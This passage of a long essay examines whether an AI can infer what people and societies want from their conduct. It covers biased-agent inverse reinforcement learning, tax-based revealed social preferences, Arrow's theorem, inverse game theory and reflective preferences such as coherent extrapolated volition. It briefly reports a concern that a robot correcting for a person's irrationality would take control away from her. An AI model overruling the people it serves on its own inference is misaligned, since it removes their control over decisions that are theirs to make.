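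Evans and colleagues drew small maps of a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store. On one map, a walker sets off on the shortest path to the café, but it passes a doughnut store and he goes in. He ignored a closer branch at the start, so a simple love of doughnuts explains his route badly. A better explanation is that he wanted the café and did not foresee the temptation. On another map, a walker takes a long detour to the café. She may be avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

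Given the walker's route, the program calculates the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and carelessness. Evans and colleagues compared its conclusions with human judgments in three experiments. In one, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the café before, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the same three explanations highest.

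The remaining experiment is the most relevant to learning from a record. The judges saw one walker make three trips, two ending at the doughnut store and one at the café. A program that allowed only for random error inferred that he preferred doughnuts. The program that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 human judges also thought he did.

That 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so the judges were about evenly split. Roughly half of them did not equate what the walker chose most often with what he liked best. We can't tell whether they were right, because the walker was invented and had no tastes to check. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement. Researchers have since modelled other failings, including limited attention in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), but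 each model covers only the errors its designers thought of.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a system on examples of behaviour whose goals are already known. The system learns to infer goals directly from behaviour, however clumsy, so nobody has to list the errors people make. This works well in simulated robot tasks, provided the new behaviour is of the same kind as the examples. To apply it to history, historians would have to label a large set of wars and famines with what the people responsible really wanted.

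Correcting for error also creates a risk when an AI acts on what it infers. The more of a person's conduct it attributes to error, the more reason it has to overrule her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot devoted to an irrational person's true preferences would take control away from her. If the robot had mistaken an unusual taste for a bias, it would be taking control without good reason.

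### What recent results add

Mathematical work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that behaviour alone is not enough to infer what people want, and specifies more exactly what else is needed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the noisy-choice model can fit any pattern of behaviour in which people choose each option at least some of the time. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the inferred want is the person's own.

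Rawat and Rust describe added assumptions that would let an observer identify what people want from what they do. The observer might know what people believe, how heavily they discount the future, and the value of one option in every situation. Alternatively, the observer might watch the same person in two environments where acts have sufficiently different consequences. Researchers can also take an aim as given and infer beliefs from conduct. Professional tennis players want to win, so researchers can work out from their serves what the players believe about each kind of serve, but the aims behind historical conduct are rarely that clear.

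Without such assumptions, many different goals fit the conduct observed so far but predict different conduct once circumstances change. This is partly because we want some things for the sake of others. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. A machine given only a list of how much she values each outcome would lack this connection, and might keep booking her appointments if the vaccine stopped working. Similarly, a state that seized coalfields to fuel its navy would have much less use for them once its ships burned oil.

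Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who misperceive what happens to them. For example, if two gambling machines pay out on 80% and 40% of plays, a player who overlooks half of her wins will see them as paying out on 40% and 20%. They prove that she will choose between them exactly as a player with the same starting beliefs who notices every win would choose between machines that really paid out on 40% and 20%. An observer who sees only which machine she plays can therefore only guess whether she is biased, however long he watches.

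An observer can detect confirmation bias by intervening. The more a player with this bias trusts a machine, the more readily she explains away her losses, and she can get stuck permanently on the worse machine. If the observer secretly rigs the machine so that she loses many times in a row, she will stay, whereas an unbiased player would leave. This test would not expose the player who overlooks half her wins, because she sees losses correctly. It is an open question whether watching without intervening could ever reveal confirmation bias.

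Historians can't rig the past as an experimenter can rig a game, but several bad harvests in a row can test a farm policy in a similar way. The test relies on knowing that the player wants to win, though. A government that keeps its policy through five bad harvests may be failing to respond to bad news, or it may not care much about preventing hunger.

Behaviour can still narrow the possibilities. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer who knows an AI system's goal and sees the results of its decisions can sometimes rule out certain actions it might take in a new setting. In other cases, two different pictures of the world fit everything the observer has seen, but the best action under one is the opposite of the best action under the other.

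It is less clear how much a wrong choice model matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even a tiny mistake about how people discount the future, or about what their acts lead to, can produce badly wrong conclusions about what they want. These are worst cases, and the paper also cites experiments in which better models of human error led to smaller mistakes. Improving the models is therefore worthwhile, but even a nearly correct one can give a badly wrong answer.

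### Aim, mistake or constraint

In history, the gap between conduct and wants usually appears as a dispute over whether an outcome was an aim, a mistake or the result of a constraint. Each reading changes a different part of the formula. If the outcome was an aim, the actor valued it. If it was a mistake, he expected a different outcome. If he was constrained, the better options were not available to him.

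| What happened | Read as an aim | Read as a mistake | Read as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government exports grain while a province starves | It wants to break a rebellious province | It believes inflated harvest reports | It has no other way to pay for imports it can't do without |
| A ban on alcohol leads to smuggling | Its backers wanted to condemn drinking, whatever followed | They thought people would obey | They preferred a tax, but parliament would pass only a ban |
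| A government fights on for a year after its defeat looks certain | It values honour above its soldiers' lives | It thinks it can still win | Its own officers would overthrow it if it made peace |

An AI that wanted to help would act differently depending on how it explained the grain exports. If they were a mistake, it would get the government accurate harvest figures. If the government exported grain because it needed foreign money, the AI would look for another source of it. If starvation was the aim, helping the government get what it wanted would mean helping to starve people, and the AI would have to decide whether to serve that want at all.

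The readings can also overlap. Suppose local officials overstate the harvest because the ruler has dismissed everyone who reported a bad one. He doesn't know that people are starving, so in a sense he is mistaken, but he also arranged not to find out. His ignorance is evidence that he cared more about hearing good news than about whether people in the province had enough to eat.

### What the archives add

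The grain exports cannot separate these readings, because each of them predicts exports. Documents often can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian starts with a 10% probability that the famine was an aim, 50% that it was a mistake and 40% that the government was constrained. She then finds minutes of a meeting at which ministers read a report of mass deaths and turned down a free shipment of foreign grain. She judges the chance of such a meeting to be 60% if they wanted the famine, 5% if they were misinformed and 10% if they were short of options. The probability of an aim is now:

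0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.06 / 0.125 = 48%

With one page of minutes, mistake falls to 20% and constraint to 32%, a change that decades of export figures could not produce. The rejected offer matters most because it proves that the ministers had an alternative and knew about it. Where no such record survives, a historian has to guess what the options were. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which wrong guesses sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inference.

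Minutes and letters can also show how people reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he holds the winning pair. We can't tell from the call alone which of these opposite motives she has, but if we could see that she called because the odds favoured her, we would know she was after the money. Minutes that record which reports a cabinet asked for, and how it interpreted them, help a historian in the same way.

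Inferring what people wanted from what they wrote depends on their words meaning what they appear to mean. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar warning about the labels inside Alice's reasoning. Officials have written "resettlement" when they meant killing. Ministers who expect others to read the minutes may keep the real argument out of them, and governments burn files. A private letter in which a minister admits something that could ruin him is better evidence than a speech, because he had little reason to invent it.

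Writing a document is also human conduct, so the theorem applies to documents too. A reader still has to assume that people seldom write the opposite of what they think in their private papers. Nearly all historians would accept that assumption, but few would accept that governments intend every result of their acts. However, the papers often show that ministers voted for the same measure for different reasons, such as fear, a desire for the coalfields, or a wish to keep their posts. In that case, even a complete archive would not reveal one shared want behind the decision.

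## Whether humanity is an agent whose choices reveal its preferences

Ministers can pass a budget together even if they vote for it for different reasons. So a society without a shared motive might still make decisions consistent enough for an observer to treat it as a single chooser with its own preferences. Economists who study taxation have made the most serious attempt to treat society this way.

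### What a tax system seems to value

An economist designing an income tax usually starts by deciding how much society gains when people at each income level have a little more to spend, then works out which taxes do best by that standard. The inverse-optimum method reverses the calculation. The economist assumes that the existing taxes are the best possible and looks for the weights on each income group's gains that would make this true.

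If the taxes are optimal, the weight on a group equals the net public cost of giving that group one euro. Isaak and Jessen (2023), in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*, explain that this cost can differ from one euro because people change how much they work. When benefits for the unemployed rise, some people stop working and the government has to pay them too, so the cost is more than one euro. A tax cut may lead people to work longer hours and pay more tax, which brings the cost below one euro.

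Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving one euro to the poorest tenth costs the treasury 1.25 euros, and giving one to the richest tenth costs 0.60 euros. Taking a euro from the richest then raises only 0.60 euros, so giving the poorest one more euro means taking 1.25 / 0.60, or about 2.1 euros, from the richest. A government that knows these costs would redistribute more if it thought this exchange worthwhile, and less if it thought it too expensive. If it does neither, it must value a euro for the poorest about 2.1 times as much as a euro for the richest.

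Isaak and Jessen did this for Germany by simulating a small rise in income for each hundredth of households in turn. The weight was about 2.9 for the poorest hundredth, 2.0 around the tenth percentile and just under 1 at the twentieth. These weights are consistent with a government that cares most about the very poor, and the method calculates them without asking anyone what they think.

Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012), in *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences*, found that under some plausible assumptions the French system puts a negative weight on the richest taxpayers. Taken literally, this means that society gains when a rich person loses a euro, even if nobody else receives it. The weight is negative when a tax cut for the rich would bring in more money than it gave away. If a cut of one euro led them to earn so much more that they paid an extra 1.20 euros in tax, the treasury would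 gain 0.20 euros, and the weight would be −0.2. The government could then make the rich better off and have more money for everyone else, but it has not done so.

Whether the weight is positive or negative depends on how strongly taxes discourage work. Economists measure this by an elasticity, the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay for extra work rises by 1%. In a working-paper version with the same title, Bourguignon and Spadaro (2005) used a French household survey from 1995 and counted health insurance contributions as a tax. The weights were positive at an elasticity of 0.1, but at 0.5 they were negative for about the richest 5%. The sign changed at about 0.35. French estimates of the elasticity run from 0.1 to 0.2 for men and average 0.5 for married women, so they fall on both sides of 0.35.

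The sign also depends on how common very high incomes are. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a standard description of top incomes, the weights stay positive only if the marginal tax rate, the rate on an extra euro earned, is at most 3 / (3 + *a*), where *a* is larger when very high incomes are rarer. The highest rate in the French data was 57%. If *a* is 2.1, as one study of the very highest French incomes found, the limit is 59% and the French rate is within it. The rate would exceed the limit if *a* were 2.5, which lowers the limit to 55%. It would be odd if whether a nation resented its rich depended on such a small statistical difference.

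### A value or a mistake?

Bourguignon and Spadaro offer three explanations for the negative weights. The tax authority may underestimate how much taxes discourage work, it may want the rich to have less, or it may not be maximising anything. They find the second and third more likely, and note that real tax schedules may result more from political forces than from any well-defined social aim.

As with the general who attacks 70% of the time, observing more of the same conduct wouldn't show which explanation is right, but other evidence might. If officials told the finance minister that a lower top rate would raise revenue, and he refused because he thought the rich had too much already, the negative weight reflects a value. If the treasury assumed in its forecasts that the rich would work just as hard at any rate, the weight reflects a mistake. If the government agreed to the top rate to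 secure a coalition deal, the weight may not reflect any value.

Most countries look less odd than France. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* covers 17 European Union countries and the United States, and finds few negative weights except on the working poor in some countries. Those weights are hard to accept as values, since few people want cleaners and farmhands to have less for its own sake. Isaak and Jessen found weights for the German working poor only slightly below those for people in the middle. They attribute the difference from earlier results to models that restricted how people could change their working hours, so some of the strange "social values" probably come from economists' models.

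### Taking morals from the tax code

Economists who advise governments have to decide how much weight to give gains for the rich relative to gains for the poor, and many would prefer not to make that judgment. One proposal is to infer the weights from actual policy, which would replace a moral choice with a measurement. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, tested this proposal on American taxes from 1979 to 2010 and did not endorse it.

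With an elasticity of 0.3, the top 1% of earners had a weight above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, compared with a population average of 1. Economists conventionally assume a weight close to zero for this group. The top weight had also risen sharply since 1980, because a 1986 reform cut the top rate on earned income from 50% to 28%. Lockwood and Weinzierl point out that the reform may have improved a badly designed tax code without any change in what Americans thought fair. But the results depend heavily on which year's weights are used. Under the 2010 weights, Americans should have been willing to give up 4.3% of the growth since 1979 to have it shared equally across incomes, compared with about three times as much under the 1980 weights.

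Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that at least one of three common assumptions must be false: that tax policy reflects the public's values, that the public's beliefs about how taxes affect earnings match economists' estimates, and that the public cares little about an extra dollar for the very rich. Surveys seem to count against the first. Only about 35% of Americans think the political process reflects the average citizen's interests, and most say high earners pay too little tax. But in Lockwood and Weinzierl's online survey of 200 people, those first shown who pays federal taxes were much less likely to say high earners pay too little, so Americans might approve of their tax code if they knew more about it.

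*The Welfare of Nations* (Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues, 2025) treats the weights a country gives to different people's well-being as a blend of individual views, in which the views of people with more political power count for more. It estimates that the American system gives the most weight to people with high incomes, and the French system to people with low incomes. It also notes that different political systems can produce the same taxes as different social preferences. A tax code that favours the rich could come from a country that admires wealth or from one whose rich people have the most influence. To separate the two explanations, the paper estimates power from voter turnout and assumes that people's views are as close to their self-interest as is consistent with the country's taxes.

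### Majorities that go in circles

The inverse-optimum method assumes that society's choices follow one consistent ranking. A society may have no such ranking, even if all its members have sensible preferences and equal power. Suppose a country has three groups of equal size and must choose a policy towards a hostile neighbour.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
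| Officers | Attack | Blockade | Peace |
| Townspeople | Blockade | Peace | Attack |
| Farmers | Peace | Attack | Blockade |

The townspeople want to pressure the neighbour but fear bombardment. The farmers sell grain across the border, so a long blockade would hurt them more than a short war. Officers and farmers prefer attack to blockade, officers and townspeople prefer blockade to peace, and townspeople and farmers prefer peace to attack. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) uses one to argue that society has no single aggregate view for an AI to discover.

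No utility function fits these majorities, because attack would need a higher utility than blockade, blockade a higher utility than peace, and peace a higher utility than attack. A learner that allows for random error will fit one anyway. Each policy wins one contest by two to one and loses the other by two to one, so the best fit gives all three the same utility. This would represent the country as indifferent among the policies, although everyone in it prefers some to others.

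If the learner sees only the country's final action, its conclusion about what the country wants depends on the order of the votes. When parliament first chooses between attack and blockade, attack wins and then loses to peace. When it first chooses between blockade and peace, blockade wins and then loses to attack. Whichever policy enters the voting last wins, so the learner would mistake a result of the chairman's agenda for a national preference.

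Fitting one utility function can cause problems even without a cycle. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how the usual methods of training chatbots reduce many people's judgements to a single score for each answer. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains that the standard way of fitting these scores ranks the options as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it.

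Suppose 60 people rank attack first, blockade second and peace third, while 40 rank blockade first, peace second and attack third. An option gets one point for each option a person ranks below it, so attack gets 120 points, blockade 140 and peace 40. If people compare every pair equally often, the learner will rank blockade highest, although 60% of them prefer attack to everything else. Without peace on the list, attack beats blockade by 60 points to 40, so the learner reverses its ranking of the two even though nobody's preference between them has changed.

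### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that problems of this kind are unavoidable. His theorem, which he first published in 1950, is about rules that turn individual rankings into a ranking for the group. In its usual modern form it sets four conditions:

- The rule gives a complete and consistent group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
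- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always settle the group's.

With at least two people and at least three options, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the third, as the example shows. A learner with one utility function always produces a consistent ranking, so it must break one of the other three if it is to handle any rankings people might have. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a training method that goes against unanimous preferences and consistent majorities less often than the standard one, but the method can't remove the conflict among Arrow's conditions.

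The theorem does not show that any particular society is inconsistent. If people disagree only about how much to spend on the army, and each prefers amounts closer to her own favourite, majorities will not cycle. The theorem also uses only people's rankings, not the strength of their preferences. If the farmers dread a blockade far more than the officers dislike peace, adding up those strengths might settle the matter. Baum objects that this requires comparing strengths between people, some of whom hold values they would not trade for anything. Conduct is also a poor measure of strength, because what people give up to get something depends partly on how much they have.

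### An arms race that neither side wants

States in an arms race do not even vote on a common policy. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to arm, with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by restraining. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by restraining. A does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both arm and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both restrained. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no actor gains by changing course alone, even if all would prefer another outcome.

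An observer who treated the two states as a single agent, humanity, would see it choose payoffs of 1, 1 every year when 3, 3 was available. The observer would infer by revealed preference that humanity prefers the arms race. Both states want the opposite, and an AI that believed this inference might help them arm faster.

The observer is wrong about the options, because neither state could choose mutual restraint alone. Once B had armed, A could get only 1 or 0. If the two states later signed and kept a treaty with inspections, that would be much better evidence of what they wanted, because mutual restraint would then have been available. The lack of a treaty would show little about what they wanted, since states often fail to reach agreements that both would welcome.

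### Inferring what each player wants

Inverse game theory avoids this mistake by inferring separate payoffs for each player. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, note that a player cannot simply pick her favorite outcome, because she has to anticipate what the others will do. The learner therefore looks for payoffs that would make everyone's conduct an equilibrium. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, show that a computer can find such payoffs efficiently when a few numbers can describe them.

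Many different payoffs may still fit. Mutual arming shows only that each state likes arming at least as much as being the only one unarmed, which could be true of four very different states:

| Kind of state | Both restrain | It alone arms | Both arm | It alone restrains | What would help it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted to cheat | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | A treaty with inspections |
| Only afraid | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Proof that its rival is not arming |
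| Fond of the race | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | More weapons |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, note that the payoffs in the last row fit any equilibrium. They try to learn the whole set of payoffs that fit, and leave the choice among them for later. Even learning the set can be impossible. If a state in equilibrium chooses restraint very rarely and otherwise arms, the two must be equally good for it, since otherwise it would always choose the better option. If it never chooses restraint, restraint may be far worse. No finite record can distinguish never from very rarely, so the learner can't tell which set of payoffs is right. The problem becomes solvable if the learner can assume that players take each action either never or with at least some minimum probability.

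More varied conduct would also help. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, calculate how much variation a researcher needs to recover firms' payoffs when they compete over many periods. In their smallest example, the market has two possible states and two firms each have two possible actions. To recover one firm's payoffs, the researcher must see its rival follow three different patterns of behaviour and see the firms' actions affect the future market in two different ways.

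The patterns must also differ substantially. Liu and Lin studied 241 American air routes on which both American Airlines and Southwest appeared. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the quarterly observations, so the data contain little evidence of how American behaves without it. They estimate that they would need about 35 times as much information for even the best-measured effect of the rival to be useful. A record in which both states always arm is even less informative, because it never shows how either would treat a rival that showed restraint.

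*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that watching the same actor in two groups can narrow down what it wants. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), the observer pays the players to see how their behaviour changes. Historians have rough equivalents when a state changes allies or a foreign subsidy makes peace more profitable. But most methods of this kind assume that the players are in equilibrium, which is doubtful for governments that badly misjudge each other.

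### Whose choices they were

Inverse game theory can give France and Germany separate payoffs, but it still treats each as one player, so someone has to decide whose preferences count towards France's. Baum calls this the question of standing. He separates it from measurement, which is finding out each person's views, and aggregation, which is combining them. Measurement alone can change the result enormously. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, in which the rates ranged from −6% to infinity.

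Baum argues that designers cannot leave these questions to the AI, because it would need answers before it could begin. To poll people on who should count, it would first have to decide whom to poll. Women in the United States, for example, gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

For most of history, a few people made states' decisions, and the law usually gave women, the poor, enslaved people and colonised peoples no part in them. An AI that infers what a society wants from its laws is counting the preferences of the people who made those laws. A slave code is good evidence of what slaveholders wanted, but to learn what enslaved people wanted, one has to look at their escapes, revolts and purchases of their own freedom, and allow for how dangerous these were. People who act more often than others can also have too much influence on what an AI learns. Baum gives the example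 of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from whoever wrote to it on Twitter, so a vocal minority taught it obscenities that most people did not want.

Nearly everyone in the historical record is dead. Their conduct can be evidence about living people, who resemble them in many ways, even if the dead have no standing. Giving them standing would matter a great deal, because they outnumber the living by more than ten to one. One argument for it is that people care about what happens after their death, and courts enforce their wills. On the other hand, the dead can't correct their mistaken beliefs, such as the belief in witches, and they don't have to live with the results. Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who thought it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. That rule excludes future generations as well as the dead. Baum worries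 about excluding future generations because there may be vastly more people in the future than there are now.

Excluding all the dead would let killers change what a learner concludes a society wants. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that people could change a society's aggregate values by changing who belongs to it, even through genocide. The survivors of a massacre may agree with each other more than the whole population did before. A learner that counted only the living would then find that the society had apparently adopted the killers' view. Giving standing to the victims would prevent this, without necessarily giving standing to everyone who has ever died.

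### Groups that can be agents

A defender of collective preferences can reply that some groups, though not all, are agents. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organised groups such as companies, courts and states can be agents in their own right, because they form beliefs and aims, act on them, and have ways of correcting themselves when these conflict.

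Part of the argument rests on a problem similar to Condorcet's. Suppose three ministers agree that their country should attack if and only if its neighbour is about to invade and their own army is ready.

| Minister | Is the neighbour about to invade? | Is the army ready? | Should we attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

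The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each minister's answers are consistent. To act sensibly, the cabinet needs a procedure, such as voting on the first two questions and deriving the third answer from the results. It will then attack, although two of its three members think it should not. List and Pettit argue that cases like this show a group's view can differ from the view of most of its members.

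If they are right, a state's conduct can be good evidence of the state's own aims. But the same argument makes it weaker evidence of what its people want, since even a cabinet may act against the judgement of most of its ministers. Whether an AI should care about fulfilling a state's aims against the wishes of its people is a separate question.

The argument does not seem to extend to humanity, which has no procedure for forming a common view or noticing that its decisions conflict, though the United Nations does a little of this on some subjects. During the Cold War, for example, some governments built nuclear weapons while others campaigned to ban them, and nobody had the job of reconciling these policies.

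### Acting only where people agree

Perhaps an AI doesn't need a complete ranking of everything. The forum discussion *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) opens with the argument that people disagree so much that no AI could be aligned with humans in general. A commenter replies that the world could still improve "in ways that would please almost everyone", for example by saving people who are dying of cancer. An AI could make those improvements without trying to align with humans in general.

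This avoids Arrow's theorem, which applies only to rules that rank every option. It also makes cycles much less likely. If the AI acts only where at least 90% of people agree, a cycle needs at least ten policies. Anyone with a consistent ranking must object to at least one step in the cycle, so with fewer than ten steps, more than 10% of people would object to one of them. In the arms race, both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming, so an AI could help them inspect each other's bases without deciding which side deserved to win. The AI would have to learn of this agreement from evidence other than the arming.

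The post responds that agreement is rarer than it looks. Some people think death is natural and necessary, and might regard an AI that greatly extended life as evil. The post does accept that most people in most cultures consider murder worse than assault, and assault worse than theft.

Agreement of this kind leaves many political questions open. In the dispute over attack, blockade and peace, every comparison splits the country two to one, so the AI would have no agreement to act on. The rule also favours existing arrangements, because a fairly small group that benefits from them can block any change. How small that group looks depends on whose preferences count. On an eighteenth-century sugar island where nine people in ten were enslaved, abolition would have pleased almost everyone if enslaved people counted, but almost no one if only the people who wrote the island's laws did.

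## The case for asking what people would want on reflection

Counting everyone on the sugar island would still mean taking each person's wants as they stood. Suppose a planter opposed abolition partly because he believed that enslaved people felt less pain than he did. Many philosophers, and some economists, think that a want based on such a mistake should count only after the mistake is corrected. For them, what people would want on reflection is what matters, and conduct is at most a starting point for working that out.

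The economist John Harsanyi stated this view in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). A person's *manifest* preferences are those her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her *true* preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for a rational choice. Harsanyi wanted to define the good of society by people's true preferences alone.

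Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy holds that the final test of what is good for someone is her own wants, so he did not mean that experts should overrule people. In his view, if we say that she wants something bad for her, we can only mean that it conflicts with what she wants at a deeper level. A patient who demands antibiotics for a cold also wants to get well, and a doctor who refuses can appeal to that wish. True preferences may still be cruel, so Harsanyi excluded sadism and malice by a separate rule.

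### Full information

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a way of correcting desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at suitable moments. Brandt considered a desire irrational if it would fade under this treatment. For example, a man who has disliked dogs since one bit him at the age of four might lose the dislike by dwelling on how few dogs bite. Nobody may praise, scold or bribe him during the process, so that only the facts can change him.

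What a fully informed person wants for herself may not suit someone less informed. She wouldn't want a guidebook, for instance, even though a lost tourist needs one. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), therefore asks what the informed person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton concludes that these are good for Lonnie, even though he has no desire for them.

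### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, turned the idea into a proposal for what an extremely powerful AI should do. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. The AI would work out the volitions of everyone alive and act where they agree. Yudkowsky attached several conditions:

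| Condition | What the AI has to predict |
|---|---|
| We knew more | What Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was |
| We thought faster | What people would choose with more time or greater mental powers |
| We were more the people we wished we were | What people would want without the motives they would like to lose |
| We had grown up farther together | What people would want after long contact with each other, rather than after thinking alone |
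| The extrapolation converges | Whether the answer is predictable or depends on decisions people have yet to make |
| Our wishes cohere | Whether many people would firmly agree and few would firmly object |
| Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish | Which desires people would want the AI to include, and whether they would prefer another procedure altogether |

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good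 reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the same essay, he had doubts about building these rules into the first version, because requiring wide agreement could make a bad design hard to replace.

If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop safely and visibly. The essay doesn't contain an algorithm, and Yudkowsky calls the step that turns facts about Fred into Fred's volition "something complicated". He also advises people against extrapolating each other's volitions. A helpful friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. An AI might do better, but someone would have to show that it did.

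### Why the record counts for less

During the yellow fever epidemic of 1793, families in Philadelphia sent for the physician Benjamin Rush, who bled his patients heavily. The families wanted their relatives to live and mistakenly believed that bleeding would help. An AI that took their conduct at face value would infer that they wanted the bleeding itself, but that apparent want disappears once the belief is corrected. Such cases are the easiest for the reflective view because the aim is clear.

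Desires that people disown are a harder case. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. This conclusion gives more weight to Fred's wish to be a better man than to his wish to kill, and only the wish to kill would have shown in his conduct.

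People also act under duress, but reflection doesn't correct for this in the same way. A prisoner who signs a false confession to end a beating may know all the facts and reason perfectly well. By Harsanyi's definition, he might truly prefer signing to being beaten. He would rather do neither, and a careful student of revealed preference would agree, since he didn't have that option. Some of what looks like using reflection to correct the historical record is therefore just an accurate account of the options people had.

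### Regret, apology and repeal

On reflection, people sometimes publicly reject their earlier decisions, and an AI that learned only from those decisions would miss this. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary who oversaw the escalation of the Vietnam War, wrote in *In Retrospect* (1995) that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong". In 1988 the United States Congress apologised for the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and granted each survivor $20,000. Americans wrote a ban on alcohol into their constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933.

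McNamara's case is the closest to what Harsanyi had in mind, because he was the same man with more information and nearly thirty years to think. The apology for internment came mostly from people who had not made the decision. Franklin Roosevelt, who signed the order in 1942, died in 1945, so the apology is only weak evidence of what he would have thought on reflection. Many voters lived through both the ban on alcohol and its repeal, but by 1933 the country was in a depression and the government badly needed the tax on drink, so their circumstances had changed as well as their opinions.

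Regret often follows failure, whatever the person thinks of the aim. People who succeed seldom express regret, but when they do, it is much better evidence that they would reject what they did on reflection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister who lost a war expresses regret 60% of the time if he would reject the war on reflection, and 40% of the time if he would not. His regret is then only 1.5 times as likely in the first case as in the second. If he won the war, the figures might be 20% and 1%, making his regret 20 times as likely in the first case.

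People can also regret having been kind. A farmer who lost his land for hiding a fugitive may say that he would never do it again. He might say this because he now understands the risks or because he is bitter, and on most accounts only the first is reflection. Regret shows that a person's attitude has changed, but someone still has to judge whether the earlier or later attitude is better informed or more careful.

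### Whether the idealised self has authority

Even if an AI could predict exactly what a fully informed version of you would want, it is not obvious that you should care. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that such a person could compare the lives open to you. She would have to know what each life is like from the inside, but life on an Amish farm is different for someone who has known nothing else than for someone who arrives after twenty years in Manhattan. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones change what the later ones are like. If she forgets each life before beginning the next and remembers them all at the end, it is unclear how anyone with all those memories would weigh them. Sobel also worried that she might see your ordinary ignorance as you would see severe brain damage, and conclude that you would be better off dead.

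In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati raised the related worry that acquiring so much information and experience would change someone's character. A pacifist who learned exactly what it is like to enjoy battle might become a soldier. The fact that the soldier developed from the pacifist doesn't by itself give the pacifist a reason to take the soldier's advice.

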